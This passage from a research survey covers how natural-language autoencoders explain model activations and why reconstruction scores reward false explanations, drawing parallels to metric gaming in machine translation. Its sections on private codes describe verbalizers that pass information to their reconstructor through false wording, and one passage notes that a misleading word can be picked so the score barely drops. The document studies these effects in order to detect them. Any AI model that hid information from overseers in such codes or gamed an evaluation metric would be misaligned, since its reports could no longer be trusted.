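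Invented details take up space, so limiting an explanation's length discourages padding. The limit doesn't discourage replacing a true detail with a false one that takes up no more space, such as writing "Friday" when the truth is "Tuesday".

False wording may even help reconstruction. Lek and colleagues, in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give an example where the text gives the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA explanation gives the real name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong and contradict one another. But they could still indicate to the reconstructor that someone's real name has just appeared, and perhaps something about its spelling.

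### True information that earns nothing

The objective can also fail to reward a true and informative claim. Lek and colleagues prove this for the version where activations and guesses both have length 1, even with the best possible reconstructor.

Many different activations can lead a verbalizer to write the same explanation. Let H be one of them drawn at random, let μ be their mean, and let u be the reconstructor's guess. Expanding the square gives

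E‖H − u‖² = E‖H‖² + ‖u‖² − 2u·μ = 2 − 2u·μ.

The reconstructor can only choose u. The product u·μ is largest when u points in the same direction as μ, and it then equals the length of μ. The lowest achievable loss is therefore

2 − 2‖μ‖.

The explanation affects the best achievable loss only through the mean of the activations compatible with it. If an explanation rules out half of the possible activations but leaves the mean unchanged, the loss stays the same.

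In their example, an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, that is, to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The explanation "horizontal" correctly excludes two of the four. The last two rows of this table add other explanations for comparison:

| Explanation | Activations still possible | Mean | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Right, left, up, down | (0, 0) | 2 |
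| "Horizontal" | Right, left | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Right or up" | Right, up | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |
| "Right" | Right | (1, 0) | 0 |

"Horizontal" and "right or up" are equally informative, since each halves the number of possibilities, but "horizontal" does not improve the score. If the reconstructor guesses "right", the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half. If it guesses "up", the error is always 2. The average error is 2 for every guess, the same as with no explanation.

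The example proves that the blind spot exists but doesn't show how much information it affects, because real activations have thousands of dimensions and probably seldom form perfectly opposed pairs. Lek and colleagues propose a reward called Flow-NLA that avoids the blind spot. The reconstructor receives the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to choose between them, so the word now earns a reward.

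On Gemma-3-12B, 61% of the claims in Flow-NLA explanations were unsupported or contradicted by the input, compared with 78% for an NLA trained with the ordinary reward. A judge answering classification questions from the explanations did about equally well with both (84%). The new objective may not account for the whole drop in unsupported or contradicted claims, because the researchers also ran the models differently. The new reward still doesn't measure whether claims are true.

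### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto measured how much a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B depends on its specific claims. The audit uses a normalized reconstruction score instead of FVE:

r = (c − floor) / (1 − floor).

Here c is the cosine similarity between the activation and its reconstruction, after subtracting an average. The floor is the same similarity for mismatched pairs. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect recovery. The explanations averaged 0.84 on ordinary web text.

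A language model then picked out the specific claims that stood out in each explanation. An editing model changed these claims one at a time to false or different alternatives, such as Friday instead of Tuesday. The reconstructor processed each edited text, and a claim counted as grounded if changing it lowered the score by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, only 2.1% of 1,517 claims were grounded. The share was 1.6% with a stricter threshold of 0.10 and 4.2% with a looser one of 0.02.

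The result depends on careful editing. In a check of two editing models, one made valid changes only 68% of the time. Most of its invalid edits also rewrote nearby material, which made about seven times as many claims look grounded as really were. The audit used the other model, whose edits were valid 99% of the time. Edits that should have had no effect rarely moved the score by more than 0.017, so random variation doesn't explain the grounded claims either.

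The 2% figure is a lower bound, because a reconstruction score can miss information that the activation contains. In a control using a topic known to be encoded, the score detected the topic only 28% of the time. If the flip test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true figure would be about 7.5%. This is only a rough estimate, since the control added text to explanations instead of flipping claims, and specific facts may be harder to detect than topics.

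Repetition could also hide how much the reconstructor depends on a claim. The NLA explanation of the carrot couplet mentions a rabbit in nearly every snippet. Replacing one mention with "mouse" would leave the others in place, so the reconstruction might barely change even if it depended heavily on the rabbit.

An ungrounded claim can still be true. The explanation may correctly include "Tuesday" even if the reconstructor doesn't use it. Dingeto attributes the low figure largely to facts that were missing from the activation, which fits how few specific facts the probes could recover. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the verbalizer is leaving out facts that the activation contains. The audit does show that a high score for a whole explanation is almost no evidence about any particular name, date or quotation in it.

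Dingeto also altered whole explanations to find out what the score of 0.84 rests on:

| Change to the explanation | Score | Share of original score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Mask function words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 | 85% |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 | 37% |
| Mask content words | 0.04 | 4% |

The reconstructor clearly uses the content words, since the score nearly vanishes without them. This is consistent with the result for single claims, because twenty words about a tenant, a deposit and a complaint can together establish the gist, and the reconstruction will then still score well if the explanation gets the day of the week wrong.

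### Training an NLA on false statements

If reconstruction required true explanations, an NLA that began with false statements would have to correct them to score well. Lek and colleagues cite a study of initialization that tested this by training NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B and changing only the texts that Claude wrote for the warm start. The control used Claude's normal guesses. For the other NLA, the researchers asked Claude for statements that were related to the text but entirely false. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

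After training, the researchers used both NLAs to explain activations from 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations into claims and judged them against the input, with partial credit:

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Claims supported by the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The false statements initially gave the second NLA a much lower FVE than the control. Reinforcement learning closed almost the whole gap but barely corrected the claims. The control still made supported claims about eleven times as often, a difference that comparing the two by FVE would not have shown.

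The low figure for the control isn't specific to this training run. Using a different judge, Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims made by Anthropic's released NLA for the same model were unsupported or contradicted.

The researchers offer two possible explanations for the second NLA's score. The first is that a few true fragments are enough to produce it. Even when asked for falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and earlier work had found that an explanation's final paragraph, which describes the last token, matters far more for reconstruction than the rest. In a side experiment, an NLA whose warm start kept only that final paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67. This agrees with Bazzani and Mossing's result for the last 12 tokens.

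The other possibility is that the false claims themselves carry information about the activation. Claude invents different details about a craft workshop than about a legal notice, and a reconstructor can learn which invented details go with which activations. The middle text would then work like *melharuco para o tat*, which made no sense to a Portuguese reader but contained enough information for the system to return the original. In experiments with synthetic text, Dingeto found wording of this sort, which only the jointly trained reconstructor could use correctly. The two causes could operate together, and the study doesn't separate them.

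Another experiment in the study shows that reinforcement learning removes some bad content. The researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start text, and the verbalizer learned to end each explanation with it. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the input can help the reconstructor, so training doesn't discourage it in the same way.

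These results come from one small, older model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's configuration. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 made supported claims at least three times as often as the control, so such low rates aren't inevitable. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than either NLA's in the table. Comparing FVE between models is unreliable because it depends on the model and layer, but this comparison gives no reason to think that a higher score means more accurate claims.

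### Evidence that reconstruction tracks content

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text, had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge which claims in the explanations were true of the input, and deleted the claims one at a time. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text's subject hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. The pattern held on average but was noisy for individual texts, and the researchers describe the reconstructor as only a weak check on any single claim.

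This is consistent with Dingeto's audit, because deleting a claim removes more information than changing its value does. Changing "written on a Tuesday" to "written on a Friday" still tells the reconstructor that the letter has a date, which deleting the claim would not. A claim can therefore help reconstruction even if its particular value makes no difference. Subject matter may also explain some of the gap between true and false claims, since claims about a text's theme are more often true than claims about details, and deleting a theme removes more of the gist.

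The NLAs for Claude also passed tests for hidden messages in the wording. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their snippets or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. If the verbalizer had been passing information through odd word choices or the order of the snippets, these changes should have destroyed it. But a false statement that the reconstructor had learned to interpret would survive them, because "Portuguese fishing villages" means much the same in French.

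Condensing the explanation to two or three sentences also reduced the FVE substantially, as did making it coherent by removing contradictory claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected this, since both changes remove information. But contradictory claims can't all be true, so the second result also suggests that some wording that helps the reconstructor would mislead a person who took it literally.

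Blasi Núñez and colleagues provide stronger evidence that verbalizers respond to specific content. They tested Anthropic's released NLAs for four open models on analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". For this analogy, they added the activations for "king" and "woman", subtracted the activation for "man", and gave the result to the verbalizer. The explanations named the target word (here, "queen") 80% to 87% of the time. They often mentioned the added words but almost never the subtracted one.

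The verbalizer might have detected "woman" and named "queen" as a related word. To check this, the researchers selected analogies in which the verbalizer never mentioned the target when given the third word's activation alone. With the combined vector, it still mentioned the target 77% to 82% of the time. This accuracy is impressive because the vectors were unlike anything in the NLAs' training. But the task was easy in one important respect, because each original activation came from the word being tested, in a short prompt. A date mentioned 200 tokens earlier may leave a much fainter trace in the activation.

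### Steering with an edited explanation

The reconstructor can also turn an edited explanation into a change in the target model's behaviour. For the carrot couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced every reference to the rabbit rhyme in the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from each version and took the difference:

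Δ = R(edited explanation) − R(original explanation).

Adding a scaled copy of Δ to the model's activation at the line break changed the rhyme. When the scaling was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

The intervention worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the version rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The weaker results on Opus may therefore be due to the choice of layer, though the plan could also be spread over several tokens.

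The vector might have made the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had been planning. The experiment with even and odd numbers is more convincing on this point, because the edit changed only "reward" to "penalty". That edit also had a greater effect than a random vector. But the model's original preference for even numbers was sensitive to small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reliably reproduce the experiment through the public version of the model.

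Successful steering shows that the reconstructor has learned which directions in activation space correspond to certain words, and that the target model responds to those directions, but it is weaker evidence that the original explanation was right. A person could write a sentence about a violin, pass it through the reconstructor, and perhaps make the model mention violins, even if the original activation had nothing to do with music. A useful control would be to edit a known confabulation, such as by changing the white jacket in the explanation of the couplet to a coat, and compare the effect with that of changing the rabbit to a mouse. If both edits altered the model's output equally readily, steering couldn't distinguish what the activation contained from what the verbalizer had made up.

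## What happens when the score becomes the training target

Researchers train an NLA's verbalizer to reduce reconstruction error, then report the same error, as FVE, to describe how well the NLA works. Translation developers do something similar when they use one metric both to train a system or choose its translations and to evaluate the results. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this metric interference. An output can score higher because it is better or because it has some property that the metric wrongly rewards, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

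### Choosing translations with a metric

In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a translation system samples a pool of candidate translations and scores each one against the others, which take turns standing in for the reference. It then outputs the candidate with the best average score:

ŷ = argmax over y in C of (1/|C|) Σ M(x, y, y′), summed over all y′ in C.

Here x is the source sentence, C is the pool and M is the metric. A translation that resembles many other likely translations is probably close to correct. But nobody has checked the translations in the pool, so one with a shared mistake can score highest. If 15 of 20 candidates for the tenancy clause contain "must not", they raise one another's scores.

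Pombal and colleagues tried this with Tower-v2-7B, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, sampling 20 candidates per sentence. They compared the results with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and uses no metric. These are the scores for English–Chinese, on scales where higher is better:

| How the translation was chosen | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
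| Greedy decoding | 44.5 | 87.2 | 72.9 |
| MBR with BLEU | 44.3 | 87.2 | 72.8 |
| MBR with COMET | 40.2 | 88.4 | 72.6 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 39.1 | 87.1 | 74.3 |

Choosing translations by their COMET scores raised COMET and lowered BLEU by more than four points. By a published rule of thumb, a gain of over one COMET point means people would prefer the new translations more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues think that figure is too high here, because the translations were chosen using COMET. At WMT 2024, a larger Tower model that used MBR with COMET ranked first by automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs, but human raters didn't rank it first in all of them.

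BLEU penalizes good wording that differs from the reference, so the fall in BLEU doesn't prove that the translations got worse. Selecting translations with a metric can produce large, real improvements. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) generated up to 1,024 candidates per sentence and chose among them with CometKiwi, a metric that uses the source but no reference. Bilingual annotators then rated 50 English–Japanese segments for each model. Choosing from 1,024 candidates rather than taking just one raised the average rating from 44.7 to 67.4 out of 100 for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 69.4 to 74.6 for a 72-billion-parameter model.

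The same method went wrong for English–Icelandic. Scores on the neural metrics rose steadily as the number of candidates grew, while BLEU fell for every model except the largest. Tan and colleagues found that the chosen translations often mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese, which lowered the BLEU scores but not the neural ones. The models were poor at Icelandic, so the candidates may have included few good translations.

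### Why a second metric may not help

Suppose that a candidate's score is the sum of its true quality and an error, and that the two vary independently among the candidates, with normal distributions and variances σ_q² and σ_e². Picking the highest score then improves quality by an average of only

σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

times the gain in the score. The rest of the gain is error. When all the candidates are competent, quality varies little and error makes up most of the gain. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 and error a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 20 candidates scores about 2.09 above the average. Quality accounts for 0.42 of that and error for 1.67.

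Checking the result with a second metric will show the correct gain of 0.42, on average, if the two metrics' errors are independent. But if the errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.6, the second metric will show a gain of 1.42, more than three times the true gain.

Neural translation metrics probably share errors, because developers build them on similar networks and train them on similar human ratings. To look for these shared errors, Pombal and colleagues first needed an improvement that no metric had influenced, so they compared greedy translations by the 7-billion-parameter Tower model with those by a 70-billion-parameter version. COMET and chrF, a metric that counts shared runs of characters, agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of the sentences. When the smaller model used MBR with COMET instead, agreement fell to around 63%, and many of the other sentences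 gained on COMET but lost on chrF. Where chrF didn't change, COMET rose by almost two points on average.

Choosing by BLEURT distorted the relationship between COMET and chrF in a similar way, though less strongly. The averages in the table don't show this, because COMET's average fell slightly when BLEURT was used to choose. In the other language pairs, choosing by either metric raised the averages of both. COMET also drifted from human ratings in the same direction, so chrF alone doesn't explain the disagreement between the two. But Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that metrics based on shared words or characters may be biased against translations chosen by neural metrics, and they didn't measure how much of the difference is real.

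Language models used as judges have the same problem. When Prometheus 2, a model built for judging, chose the Chinese–English translations, the average rating it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

Interference was milder when a metric was used only to select training data. Pombal and colleagues trained small models on 80,000 examples selected from a pool of 10 million using different metrics. Each model tended to score best on the metric used to select its data, but filtering beat random selection on most metrics, and filtering with CometKiwi also raised BLEU from 21.7 to 26.2. A metric used only to filter training data affects the final wording less directly than one used to choose each translation.

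### Correcting the inflated score

Pombal and colleagues' correction, MintAdjust, asks what COMET score a translation would normally get, given its scores on other metrics:

1. Collect translations that COMET did not help to choose, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a regression model (they used a random forest) to predict the COMET score from the other scores.
3. Score the COMET-chosen translations with the other metrics, and use the model's prediction in place of their actual COMET scores.

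If a translation gains five COMET points but the other metrics barely change, the predicted score will barely change either. The method needs no human ratings. The other metrics may share some of COMET's errors, but combining several metrics should reduce the effect of those errors.

The improvement was small. Pombal and colleagues measured how closely each metric matched the human ratings, both in how it ranked pairs of systems and in the statistical confidence of those rankings. Overall, COMET and the corrected score both reached 0.828 out of 1. Among the best systems, the correction raised the figure from 0.678 to 0.685. Replacing COMET with another single metric gave no improvement in either comparison.

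A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from every other system's translations reached 0.866, while a plain sentence-by-sentence average of the same metrics reached 0.846. The learned version was the best of many variants the researchers compared on the same test set, so its lead may be partly due to selection.

Correcting FVE this way would require explanations that reconstruction training hadn't influenced, which the warm start provides. It would also require several other metrics that track adequacy and have different errors. Translation has many such metrics, but few exist for explanations.

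### A hotel review that translates everything

Selection can only exploit errors that already occur among the candidates. Training can make rare outputs common, so it can find errors that a developer would never see in ordinary use. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, demonstrated this with minimum risk training, which adjusts a translation model to reduce its expected loss:

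R = Σ P(ŷ | x) Δ(ŷ, y).

The sum runs over the source sentences x and the model's candidate translations ŷ. P is the probability the model assigns to a candidate, and Δ is that candidate's loss against the reference y, here derived from a metric. Training shifts probability towards candidates that score well on the metric.

An English–German model trained on BLEURT began to translate unrelated sentences as the same hotel review. The review praises the hotel's location and helpful staff in German that becomes garbled towards the end. Two nearly identical versions of it made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. The review scores 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." The average BLEURT score rose by 15% during training, while BLEU fell to zero.

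Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation training data, which probably made such sentences easy for the model to produce. They suspect that BLEURT learned from similar data to give them high scores. Training on another metric, BARTScore, produced long repetitions of "Mallorca!", perhaps because BARTScore is based on the probability a language model assigns to the text.

Training on COMET caused no such collapse. COMET rose by 13% and a related metric, UniTE, by 10% to 11%, while BLEU fell by 15%. Training on BLEURT also caused no collapse when translating into English. The failures therefore depended on the metric and the language, and adding a training objective that rewards the right individual words made them less likely. The systems are small by current standards, but the experiment shows that a metric can agree well with human raters on ordinary translations and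 still be unsafe to train on.

### How explanations change during NLA training

Reconstruction training hasn't produced a single explanation for every activation, and it couldn't, because such an explanation would reconstruct badly. It has produced less dramatic changes. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and compared the explanations at intervals, using separate language model judges for usefulness, support in the input text and writing quality. They combined the two kinds of fault into an index:

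I(t) = ½ [R(t)/R(0) + D(t)/D(0)].

R is the share of claims that the input contradicts or doesn't support, D is the number of writing defects per explanation, and time 0 is the end of the warm start. Within each run, the index rose with FVE, with a correlation of 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B.

These correlations don't show that one trend caused the other, since any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. The index also combines writing defects with unsupported or contradicted claims, and most of its rise probably reflects worse writing. Writing defects increased by a large factor, rising by 0.7 to 1.0 per explanation to roughly 1.5. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims was high from the start and rose by at most 11 percentage points.

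Even as their claims became less reliable, the explanations gained useful information and became more specific to their own activations. The researchers paired similar texts that give different answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge answered the question from the explanation alone. Its typical probability for the right answer, which would be 50% without an explanation, rose from 60–67% after the warm start to 68–82% later in training. The judge also became more confidently wrong when given the explanation of the other text, which accounts for most of the improvement in separating the pairs.

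Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that, as in the open models, their Claude NLAs' performance on their evaluations improved during training and writing quality declined. Unlike in the open models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

| Study | Target models | What the judge measured | Change during reconstruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude models | False claims about the input | Roughly flat |
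| Zhang and Turner | Qwen2.5-7B | Claims true of the input, with partial credit | Fell from 21% to 7.6% |
| Lek and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Apertus-v1.5-8B | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the input | Rose by up to 11 points |

The measures differ in ways that could affect the results. Zhang and Turner's judge skipped claims it couldn't verify or refute, while Lek and colleagues' judge counted a claim against the explanation if the text didn't support it. But even with different judges and rules, both studies found that claims about the input became less reliable in Qwen2.5-7B, so the choice of measure probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement with the Claude results.

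The target models are a more likely reason. When Lek and colleagues applied their own judge to Anthropic's released NLAs, 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 76% for both Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. They scored only finished NLAs, so their results don't show how the rates changed during training. Other possible reasons are that the warm-start texts came from different models and that the Claude explanations could be about three times as long. Scoring saved checkpoints of the Claude and open-model NLAs with one judge would separate these possibilities.

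Training length may also matter. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLAs could surface a model's latent knowledge, identify when a hint had misled it, and catch a fabrication it hadn't admitted. Results on every evaluation improved early in training, but extended training could hurt some of them. A developer who waits for FVE to stop rising may therefore train past the point where the NLA is most useful, and would do better to decide when to stop using a test that isn't part of the reward.

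### Private codes

A verbalizer and reconstructor that train together can also develop a private code, in which the wording is false but this reconstructor alone can decode it. Suppose the verbalizer writes "market" whenever a story takes place in a forest, and "forest" whenever it takes place at a market. The reconstructor can learn to reverse the swap, and the reconstruction will then be excellent even though every stated location is wrong.

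Dingeto looked for such codes in synthetic stories whose content was known exactly. Each story fills five slots in a template: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. A small language model reads the story, and the experimenter records the model's activation after the first three slots. The activation can't contain the activity or the ending, because the model hasn't reached them and the story generator chooses them at random.

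In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, then juggles and finds a bead. The explanation put her at a market with a mirror, then had her paint and find a shell. It still earned a reconstruction score of 0.94 out of 1. Changing one word at a time showed which words the reconstruction depended on:

| Word in the explanation | True word | Fall in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
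| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

Three false claims in the explanation affected the score more than the only true one, which had almost no effect. The word "paint" had the largest effect. The activation couldn't contain information about the activity, so the word must have been conveying something else about the activation. Codes like this appeared in all five standard training runs, across two kinds of story.

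To expose them, Dingeto scored the same explanations with an independent reconstructor that had never trained on this verbalizer's output. In the slots with codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims that had affected the reconstruction still did, so the drop was not simply due to a worse reconstructor. A second independent reconstructor, trained on differently phrased descriptions, gave nearly the same results.

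A swap test would not have caught these codes. A private code changes with the activation, so replacing the activation lowers the score, just as it would for an honest explanation. BLEURT's hotel review, by contrast, fails a swap test because its score stays high whatever the reference is. Paraphrasing might not catch the codes either, since a careful paraphrase would still mention the market and the mirror.

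It is unclear how common private codes are outside this setting. The stories use small fixed vocabularies, and Dingeto attributes the ungrounded claims of the released Qwen NLA mainly to facts missing from the activation. But an NLA for Pythia-160M, a small real language model, showed the pattern a private code would produce. Changing a stated word affected the reconstruction 48% of the time at a lenient threshold, but only 6% of the stated words were true.

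Lek and colleagues ran a related check on a Qwen2.5-7B NLA that they trained with a modified reward. Using a reconstructor with frozen weights, they found that explanations scored 0.47 after 200 training steps, compared with 0.33 at the warm start. At least part of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the reconstructor continuing to adapt to the verbalizer. This check adds little compute to any training run, because the warm start already provides a reconstructor to freeze.

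Someone who wants to mislead can also use the score without training anything. In another test on Pythia-160M, Dingeto replaced a true word in an explanation with a false one. A random false word lowered the reconstruction score by 0.173. The best-scoring false word, found by trying every candidate, lowered it by only 0.022, about 87% less.

### Rewarding grounded claims

If reconstruction doesn't make individual claims matter, one remedy is to reward the verbalizer for claims that do. Dingeto tried this on the released Qwen NLA, rewarding each clause that the reconstruction depended on. One version trained the verbalizer on only the highest-scoring explanations, and the other used reinforcement learning.

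Both versions raised the reward, but the share of grounded claims barely changed in the separate audit, which flipped one specific claim at a time. At the middle threshold, the share was 2.1% before training, 2.5% after the first version and 2.0% after the second, all within the range expected by chance.

The verbalizer had changed how it arranged its sentences. Suppose an explanation reads "This is a letter. It is from a tenant. It was written on a Tuesday." Removing any one of these sentences might have little effect on the reconstruction. If the verbalizer merges them into "This is a letter from a tenant, written on a Tuesday", the explanation has only one clause, which contains most of the gist, so the reconstruction now depends on every clause. The reward goes up, but the day of the week is no more reliable. Dingeto's text statistics suggest this kind of merging. The audit detected it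 because it counted claims, and the verbalizer couldn't reduce their number just by changing the punctuation.

Selecting explanations for truth didn't help much either. When one judge picked the explanation it rated most truthful out of five, a separate judge found that 69% of the claims in that explanation were false, compared with 75% in one chosen at random. Truthful explanations were apparently too rare among the samples for selection to find them.

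Rewarding truth during training can go further, at least for the facts the reward checks. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026), a forum post, describes adding a fact-checking reward to the reconstruction reward for Qwen 3.6-27B. The verbalizer then named people and places more truthfully while preserving the information needed for reconstruction. But the reward only counts exact matches with the text, so it can't check how the explanation relates those names to one another. It would also give no credit for a secret word that is in the activation but not in the text. Lek and colleagues similarly worry that any reward based on the input text would steer explanations away from information that only the activation can provide.

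Dingeto's own solution, RECAP, trains the target model instead. It adds simple decoders to the model's training so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its activations. In the synthetic stories, new verbalizers then output those facts correctly almost every time and developed no codes. With Pythia-160M, they output the chosen words correctly only about 44% to 46% of the time. RECAP also covers only content listed in advance, and it requires training the target model, so it can't help an auditor who has to examine a finished model as it is.

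### Flow-NLA

In Flow-NLA, Lek and colleagues avoid the blind spot of ordinary reconstruction by giving the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and asking it to predict the noise. After rescaling the activation h, the training program mixes it with random noise ε:

h_noisy = a·h + b·ε, where a² + b² = 1.

Let λ = log(a²/b²), so that a high λ means a nearly clean activation. The verbalizer's reward for an explanation z is

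−½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ, from λ = −8 to λ = 8,

where ε̂ is the reconstructor's prediction of the noise. The reward is higher when the explanation helps at more noise levels. With almost no noise, the activation is already visible and the explanation adds little. With almost nothing but noise, only the average matters, as in ordinary reconstruction. In practice, about 96% of the variation that distinguished competing explanations came from the middle half of the range.

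In the earlier example with four possible directions, the word "horizontal" gains about log 2 under this reward, the information in one yes-or-no answer.

The following results compare each retrained ordinary NLA with Flow-NLA for the same target model. Each cell gives the ordinary NLA first:

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B | Apertus-v1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported or contradicted claims | 84% → 72% | 78% → 61% | 81% → 73% |
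| Writing defects per explanation | 1.63 → 0.99 | 1.38 → 0.89 | 1.50 → 0.75 |
| Classifying the input text | 79.7 → 80.3 | 84.2 → 83.8 | 77.5 → 78.4 |
| Picking the true continuation | 97.6 → 96.6 | 96.2 → 96.2 | 96.0 → 95.4 |
| Predicting whether the model answers, refuses or asks for clarification | 74.9 → 72.9 | 82.4 → 84.8 | 73.6 → 69.6 |

Unsupported claims and writing defects fell for all three models, while the usefulness scores changed little. No model got better at picking the true continuation. Predictions of the model's behaviour improved for Gemma but got worse for Qwen and Apertus. The behaviour test covers only 248 conversations, so differences of a few points may be noise. Anthropic's released Qwen NLA scored clearly higher on this test, at 82.7, but also made more unsupported claims.

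Neither NLA was trained on the judges' verdicts, so these results suffer much less from metric interference than FVE does. A little interference remains because the researchers picked each run's checkpoint by its average usefulness and then reported the same usefulness scores. They did this for both methods and chose among only a few late checkpoints, so it should hardly affect the comparison.

A bigger uncertainty is what replaced the unsupported claims. The judge excludes predictions about later text and claims about the model's hidden computation, because it can't check them against the input. A verbalizer that made more of these claims and fewer about the input could look more reliable without being so. Publishing the number of claims in each category would help rule this out. The new reward slows the growth of confabulation during training, but 61% to 73% of the remaining claims are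 still unsupported or contradicted.

An earlier version of the reward had the problem it was meant to solve. The researchers had the reconstructor generate several possible activations from each explanation and rewarded explanations whose generated activations were close to the real one. The reward also included a term meant to keep the generated activations suitably varied. FVE rose from 32% to 50%, but the generated activations became too similar to one another outside the main directions of variation. The researchers noticed this only because they also tracked the activations' spread, which FVE doesn't measure.

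### Clumsier and more informative

In both the Claude and the open-model NLAs, the prose got worse while the explanations became more useful. One trained Qwen NLA from Zhang and Turner's study describes a blog post about gym exercises as "Exercise kinesiotherapy rehabilitation marketing describing adaptive resistance training equipment". The description is hard to read and partly wrong, but it conveys much of the topic in nine words.

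A judge who rewards good writing would therefore tend to choose an early checkpoint, whose explanations are smoother but less informative. Adding a fluency term to an overall quality score would have the same effect. The preference for fluency that leads readers to trust a wrong translation, as earlier sections described, could also lead them to reject a useful explanation that reads less smoothly.

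Some of the verbalizer's clumsy prose is a side effect of how researchers set up its reward, not a sign of information about the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues originally applied a logarithm to the reward to reduce the influence of very large errors. In informal experiments, removing the logarithm slowed training and slightly lowered results on one evaluation, but substantially improved writing quality and coherence at the same FVE. Flow-NLA also cut writing defects by a third or more with little change in usefulness. An editor could presumably remove this clumsiness without losing anything about the activation.

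## Checking an explanation claim by claim

An overall score can't show which parts of an explanation are wrong. Overall ratings of translations have the same limitation, so many translation researchers now ask people to mark each error instead. Interpretability researchers similarly split an explanation into claims, and a judge compares each claim with the text the target model was processing. This method catches many errors that fluency and reconstruction scores miss, but the text is only a proxy for the activation.

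### From ratings to marked errors

WMT has changed how people rate translations several times, as *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) recounts. In 2006, raters scored adequacy and fluency separately on five-point scales. From 2008 to 2016, the official method was to rank translations, and from 2017 raters gave each translation a single score that focused on adequacy. The organisers had a limited budget and relied heavily on researchers and crowd workers. For translations into English, the crowd workers compared the output with a reference translation, not with the source.

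Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework that came out of two European research projects, replaces the single judgment with a list of errors. The annotator highlights each error and gives it a category and a severity. In Freitag and colleagues' version, the accuracy category covers additions, omissions, mistranslations and untranslated text. Other categories cover fluency, terminology, style and local conventions such as date formats. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, while a minor one is noticeable but does no such harm. The score is the sum of these penalties:

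| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Major | 5 |
| Minor | 1 |
| Minor punctuation | 0.1 |
| Neutral (a matter of taste) | 0 |
| Segment too garbled for marking single errors | 25 |

Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, so the score runs from 0 (perfect) to 25. The researchers tried penalties from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it best balanced keeping rankings stable with telling systems apart. The weights are therefore a practical choice and don't measure how much harm an error does.

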